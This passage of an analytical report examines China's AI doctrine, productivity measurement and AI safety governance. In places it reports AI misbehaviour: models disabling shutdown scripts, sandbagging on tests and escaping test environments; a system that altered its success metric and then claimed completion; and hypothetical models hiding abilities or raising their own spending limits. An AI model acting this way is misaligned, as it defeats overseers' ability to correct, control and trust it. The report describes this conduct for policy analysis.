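The public could comment on the draft catalogue until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. However, one part took effect at once, requiring companies to register before they sell any listed technology abroad or license it for foreign use, and before a foreign owner takes control of it. They must report who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. The ministry's spokesperson said that exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

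*China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The registration showed that large Chinese developers could continue open releases under the temporary rules. It did not open a new market, since foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models.

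The proposal is still in tension with China's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi had already called for both open source and sharing and security and control in his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the release of open models, though it is not doing so now.

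The draft supports Thorbecke's reading. Automatic licences would let open releases continue, and the ministry says companies could export almost as soon as they file. But the licensing step would also give officials a way to intervene later. It has to come before publication, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people around the world have copied them.

Stricter rules would also hurt Chinese users, because a factory in Shandong and a start-up in Brazil download an open model from the same release, and a ban on publishing it would deny it to both. The AI Plus programme relies partly on open-source technology to make AI cheap to use, so the government has an economic reason to keep the licences automatic.

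A limit based on size is also a rough way to identify powerful AI. A well-trained model with 1.5 trillion parameters may be more capable than an older one with 3 trillion, but only the older one would be restricted. The ministry plans to adjust the catalogue as technology changes and to remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

### Applying the productivity test

To apply Xi's test, economists take the growth of output and subtract what extra capital and labour explain:

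growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − α × growth in capital − (1 − α) × growth in labour

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. If α is 0.5, a 6% increase in capital accounts for 3 percentage points of output growth.

The following example uses invented figures, with α at 0.5:

| Invented case | Output | Capital | Labour | Total factor productivity |
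|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | +5% | +6% | 0% | +2% |
| Provinces build many new data centres | +5.5% | +8% | 0% | +1.5% |
| Existing factories use AI well | +5.5% | +6% | 0% | +2.5% |

Output grows by 5.5% in both policy cases, so an official who looks only at growth would rate them equally. The building boom fails Xi's test because output grows by less than the extra capital should produce. Idle data centres make the result worse, since they add to capital but produce nothing.

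China's productivity growth was weak when the doctrine began. Brookings summarised the usual estimates in 2024: productivity grew by more than 3% a year in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, by about 1% a year in the following decade, and probably by close to zero in the last several years. This slowdown explains why Xi chose productivity growth as the test of the doctrine, but the figures don't measure whether the doctrine works because they mostly cover the years before he announced it.

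Newer figures would still need careful interpretation. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, so it also picks up statistical errors and the effects of weak demand. If customers buy fewer cars, a car factory with the same staff and robots produces less, and its measured productivity falls although its technology has not changed. A recovery in demand could make AI policy look successful for the same reason.

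Brookings also argues that most Chinese economic activity and employment is outside high technology, especially in consumer services, and that success in advanced hardware may not spread there. AI could spread more easily than solar panels did, because the same software can help a hospital and a mine. But that depends on organizations adopting it, and the funds and national projects mostly support companies that make technology.

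### Studies of AI and "new quality productivity"

Some researchers report that AI already raises new quality productive forces in Chinese companies. Their results depend heavily on how they measure both things.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Emergence of New Quality Productive Forces* (2025), by researchers at Southeast University and Jiangxi University of Finance and Economics, is the larger of two recent studies. It uses 28,293 annual observations of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2009 to 2022. The researchers measured a company's AI development by the number of AI invention patents it applied for, and its new quality productive forces by how often 284 keywords appeared in its annual report. They chose the first keywords from leaders' speeches and policy documents, then used a language model called Word2Vec to find words with similar meanings. They put both counts on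 a logarithmic scale.

Companies with more AI patents used more of the keywords. The coefficient was 0.122 in the simplest comparison and 0.025 after the researchers controlled for company size, profits, total patents and other differences. They calculate that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI development increases the index by 0.0465, or 1.94% of its average.

This increase is very small when counted in keywords. The average score of 2.40 corresponds to about ten keywords in an annual report, and an increase of 0.0465 adds roughly half a keyword. For a company that starts with no AI patents, that extra half keyword is associated with about five AI patent applications, or one standard deviation.

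The two measures also overlap. The starting keyword list includes "artificial intelligence", "digitalization", "digital economy" and "intelligent manufacturing". A company that applies for AI patents will probably mention AI in its annual report, and the mention raises its score even if the company produces no more with the same workers and machines. The researchers describe their index as fundamentally different from total factor productivity, which is the measure Xi chose.

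They ran many checks on their result:

- They used only the part of each report in which managers discuss the business.
- They divided the keywords among labourers, means of labour and subjects of labour, and found a positive result for each group.
- They left out the years after 2020 and compared companies with similar characteristics.
- They assigned AI development to companies at random 1,000 times and found effects close to zero.
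- They used historical data to separate cause from effect, such as whether a company's city was open to foreign trade under the Qing dynasty. The coefficients rose to 0.148 and 0.129.

These checks make it unlikely that the link is a coincidence, but none removes the AI and digital words from the index, which would be the simplest test for overlap. The split by keyword group comes closest, because words about skilled staff need not mention AI. The historical data can isolate the effect of AI only if a city's trading history affects today's annual reports through AI alone. Old trading ports may differ from other cities in many other ways, including their wealth, universities and foreign contacts.

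*Artificial Intelligence as a Catalyst for New Quality Productivity* (Li, Jiang and Alibekova, 2025) analysed 12,880 observations of listed Chinese companies from 2013 to 2022, excluding finance and construction. It measured AI use with machine learning and text analysis, and found a coefficient of 1.18. This is not directly comparable with the 0.025 in the other study because the two use different scales. The paper attributes the effect to digital innovation, better supply chains and easier access to information. But if AI use and digital innovation are both measured from the same company documents, part of the link may again come from shared vocabulary.

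Both studies find stronger effects in state-owned companies. AI may help these companies more, but they also have more reason to describe their work in the government's terms. The Southeast University researchers cite an earlier study by Li and colleagues in support of their own, but that study found particularly strong effects in private companies. Research on ordinary total factor productivity is closer to Xi's test, and the Southeast University researchers put the usual estimate of AI's effect on it at 1% to 1.5%.

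The economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI could raise total factor productivity across an economy by up to 0.66% over ten years. That is less than 0.07% a year, far too little to return China to its pre-2008 growth rates. The estimate predates much of what AI can now do, so it may be too low.

Neither company study can evaluate the doctrine, because their data end in 2022, before Xi introduced the term. The sampled companies were mostly using older kinds of AI, such as image recognition and industrial prediction, because ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. At most, the results show how AI and company language were correlated before the policy began.

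## How the doctrine treats AI safety

The October 2026 Opinions, as published by Xinhua, cover AI safety in two short passages. Measure 10, on AI Plus, ends by calling for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Measure 15, on market regulation, calls for stronger governance of AI, biology and other fields. Neither passage names a specific danger, a responsible agency or a deadline.

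The general requirements add the formula "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), which applies to every industry in the document. It calls for officials to plan for growth and risk together but does not specify which takes priority when they conflict.

Measure 7 is firmer about safety in commercial spaceflight and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis, which may grow "on the premise of ensuring safety" (在确保安全前提下). Measure 10 calls for both safe AI and wide use of AI, but does not make either a condition of the other. The difference may be partly due to habit, since aviation regulators have long certified aircraft before they fly.

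### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 covers protection from both accidents and deliberate harm. In the English version of the State Council's AI Plus programme published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the translator chose between "safety" and "security" case by case, according to an accompanying note.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a national guidance document, shows how broad the word 安全 is. Its list of 安全 risks includes chatbots that invent facts, models that produce illegal content, models that deceive their testers, and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. Designing Chinese chips and testing whether a model resists being shut down therefore both count as work on AI 安全.

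"Controllable" (可控) is ambiguous too. In an April 2025 speech, Xi used it first for computer hardware and software that China can make without foreign suppliers, and later for AI itself.

Because 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", official statements about it are easy to misread. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI 安全, as reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He was concerned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure, a different problem from a Chinese model escaping its developer. Counting how often 安全 appears in a policy therefore doesn't show how much its drafters worry about accidents or loss of control.

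### The April 2025 Politburo session

The safety sentence in measure 10 repeats, word for word, part of what Xi told the Politburo on 25 April 2025 at a study session on developing and regulating AI. The official report of the session, reprinted in a reading guide from the Beijing Institute of Technology (2025), is mostly about catching up. Xi admitted weaknesses in basic theory and core technology, and called for self-reliance, concentrated work on advanced chips and basic software, and an "application-oriented" approach.

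Xi then said that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities. He asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines, and to build the monitoring, warning and response systems. The Opinions kept the request for these systems almost unchanged but left out the call for faster lawmaking.

| What Xi asked for in April 2025 | Progress by early December 2026 |
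|---|---|
| Laws | Officials plan an AI law but have not passed a comprehensive one |
| Rules for applications | Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 |
| Ethical guidelines | Voluntary principles for trustworthy AI, in an appendix to the Framework |
| Monitoring, warning and emergency response | The Framework and the Opinions still call for officials to build these systems |

Foreign ministry official Sun Xiaobo told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. By December, officials had announced plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

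### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The most detailed official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and has issued a new version every September since 2024.

| Version | What it adds on loss of human control |
|---|---|
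| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle of governance |
| 3.0 (2026) | Reports of models evading control; separate sections on agents and robots; a warning about AI that improves itself |

The first two versions described loss of control as a future scenario. Version 3.0 also cites industry reports that some models have disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, while others have deliberately performed worse after detecting a test or broken out of a test environment into real systems. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that its pace and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. TC260 also wants research on shared norms for "catastrophic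 risks".

The statement of principles gives development and safety equal weight, then calls the innovation and development of AI the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the "starting point and end goal" of the work. A regulator could cite this sentence to support either approval or delay.

The Framework is guidance, not mandatory law, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law. Wen told CCTV News that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they inspect a company, and that companies that follow it may also win customers' trust.

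China's AI safety testing is still incomplete. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the regulator, said that China urgently needs routine professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Another expert described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside testers verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. The same expert said China uses "sandboxes", in which a company can try a new product under supervision and with room for mistakes.

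### What developers must do

In May 2026 the internet regulator and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk. For example, if an agent that orders hospital supplies starts changing its own spending limit, the developer should be able to notice, stop it and restore the old limit. The Straits Times describes these as requirements, but Chinese guidelines usually carry no penalties of their own.

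The main binding duty predates the doctrine and has a different purpose. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not cover a laboratory that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI risk monitoring and safety supervision, but in a general article about what the state should do.

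Outside testing of frontier models is optional in China. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party assessments, and that China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Some laboratories have gone further than the rules require. On 23 October 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing AI company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

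The method suits models whose weights anyone can download, and this model's weights became available on 4 November. TC260 warns that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one such safeguard. Filling a gap in the model's knowledge is harder than removing that training, because an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

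No Chinese rule appears to have required the change. The Framework is voluntary, and the 2023 measures focus on services that can influence the public. The proposed export ban on AI that generates malicious code gives a company that publishes its weights worldwide a reason to be careful. But the proposal came a week before the release, probably too late to affect how Moonshot trained the model. Moonshot also had reason to worry about its reputation, because an earlier model, Kimi K3, had got past the restrictions of a British government test environment in August.

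Other companies took voluntary steps at about the same time. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of frontier risks, and that DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. This is a recent change. One analysis that Thorbecke cites found that developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026.

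### Three readings of Chinese policy

Some observers think the doctrine puts growth ahead of safety, and much in the texts supports this. AI development is the Framework's "first priority", and the AI Plus programme has numerical targets for uptake but none for safety. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) notes that local governments offer AI companies money and cheaper rent. They do not appear to offer anything similar for safety testing. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, a view that makes fast deployment easier to defend.

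Officials usually present safety as a condition of growth. TC260 argues that dealing with risks early protects innovation, which makes practical sense. A chemical plant will not give a model control of its valves if the model sometimes invents readings, and one serious accident could make a whole industry reluctant to use AI. But neither the Opinions nor the Framework's principles set a minimum level of safety that a model must meet before release.

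On the third reading, the policy mainly protects political and social stability, and catastrophic risk is a newer and smaller concern. The best evidence is that the 2023 measures apply to services that can influence public opinion, however capable the underlying model is. Xi has also linked AI to political stability. In an October 2024 speech on culture, he said that the Party could not stay in power for long unless it mastered the internet, and called for Party control of the media. Later in the speech, he applied the formula on development and security to generative AI.

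Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by The News International, says that regulators turned this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. A concern with stability can also lead to work on catastrophic risk because, as Thorbecke points out, a party that wants control has little reason to tolerate uncontrolled machines.

A case in which the goals conflict would best distinguish these readings. Suppose a company builds a model that would make factories more productive and cause no political trouble, but the model hides some of its abilities from testers. If growth comes first, regulators would let the company release it with some advice. If safety is a condition of growth, they would hold it back until the tests were reliable. If stability matters most, they would step in only once they saw a threat to public order. Moonshot's decision doesn't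 settle the question, because the company limited its own model.

For now, the growth-first reading fits the policy texts best, while the stability reading best explains the main binding duty. The claim that safety is a condition of growth has the least support in the rules. The planned AI law could change that if it bases duties on what a model can do, whether or not the public uses the model.

### The proposal to pace frontier AI

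On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown, or "pacing", of frontier AI. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and said that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. He also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

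Beijing responded mainly to the second part. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

Guo may have been rejecting the idea of China as a threat as much as the idea of AI as one. The English word "fearmongering" suggests that Guo was dismissing the dangers of AI, but the Chinese phrase means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事). Accounts of the question also differ. According to Xinhua, the reporter mentioned calls by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for companies to slow down. The *Legal Daily* describes a question about American claims that China's AI threatens the United States.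 In the reply, Guo did not directly accept or reject a slowdown.

On the same day, TC260 published version 3.0 of the Framework, which includes a warning about self-improving AI. The timing was probably a coincidence, since the release came at the opening of an annual cybersecurity week, but the substance does overlap. The researcher Gabriel Wagner told The Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people might assume.

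In *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (Zhang, 2026), Ma Xingjun of Fudan University calls talk of AI doom exaggerated but wants developers to build safety into a model's basic training. In research on self-improving AI, Ma found that a system sometimes changed the measure of success and then reported that it had finished the task.

Xi took a similar position when he met President Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to China's official account, reported in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. They also agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). Neither report mentions an agreement to slow AI development.

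### Xi at the APEC meetings

China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings in Shenzhen in November 2026. In a speech to business leaders on 18 November, Xi Jinping said that new quality productive forces were developing more quickly and described China as a huge testing ground for robots, self-driving vehicles and drone delivery (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). He also said that there can be "no prosperity without security", but he was referring to peace in the region, not AI.

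The next day, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi told the other APEC leaders that the digital economy and AI were engines of growth and encouraged "the broad application of AI". In that passage, he called for secure flows of data across borders but did not mention dangers from AI itself.

Xi did raise those dangers in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation. China's account of their meeting included one line on AI, calling for more communication, prevention of security risks and constant human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more specific result from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the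 two leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

### Doctrine or rivalry

The doctrine gives Beijing a reason to resist an AI slowdown, but a weaker one than it may seem. AI meets Xi's productivity test through wide use, and most Chinese factories could spend years learning to use the models that already exist. A pause in training larger models would therefore slow progress toward the doctrine's goals much less than a pause in adoption, and the government already accepts some delay in adoption to protect jobs.

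Other parts of the doctrine do conflict with a pause. Xi's definition begins with revolutionary breakthroughs in technology, and in April 2025 he said China must break through in basic theory and methods to gain the advantage in AI. A country that sees itself as behind has little reason to accept a limit that would keep its rival ahead. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The Guardian that Beijing treats AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not accept a pause shaped by American companies.

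Rivalry alone can explain this. Trump has no doctrine of productive forces, yet he also dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei's proposal also included chip controls that would have kept China behind while both sides slowed. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what safety cooperation would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. On 16 November, shortly before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, Washington again tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

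A better test would be to offer a slowdown that bound both countries equally and did not restrict China's access to chips. If Beijing refused, its commitment to growth would become a more likely explanation.
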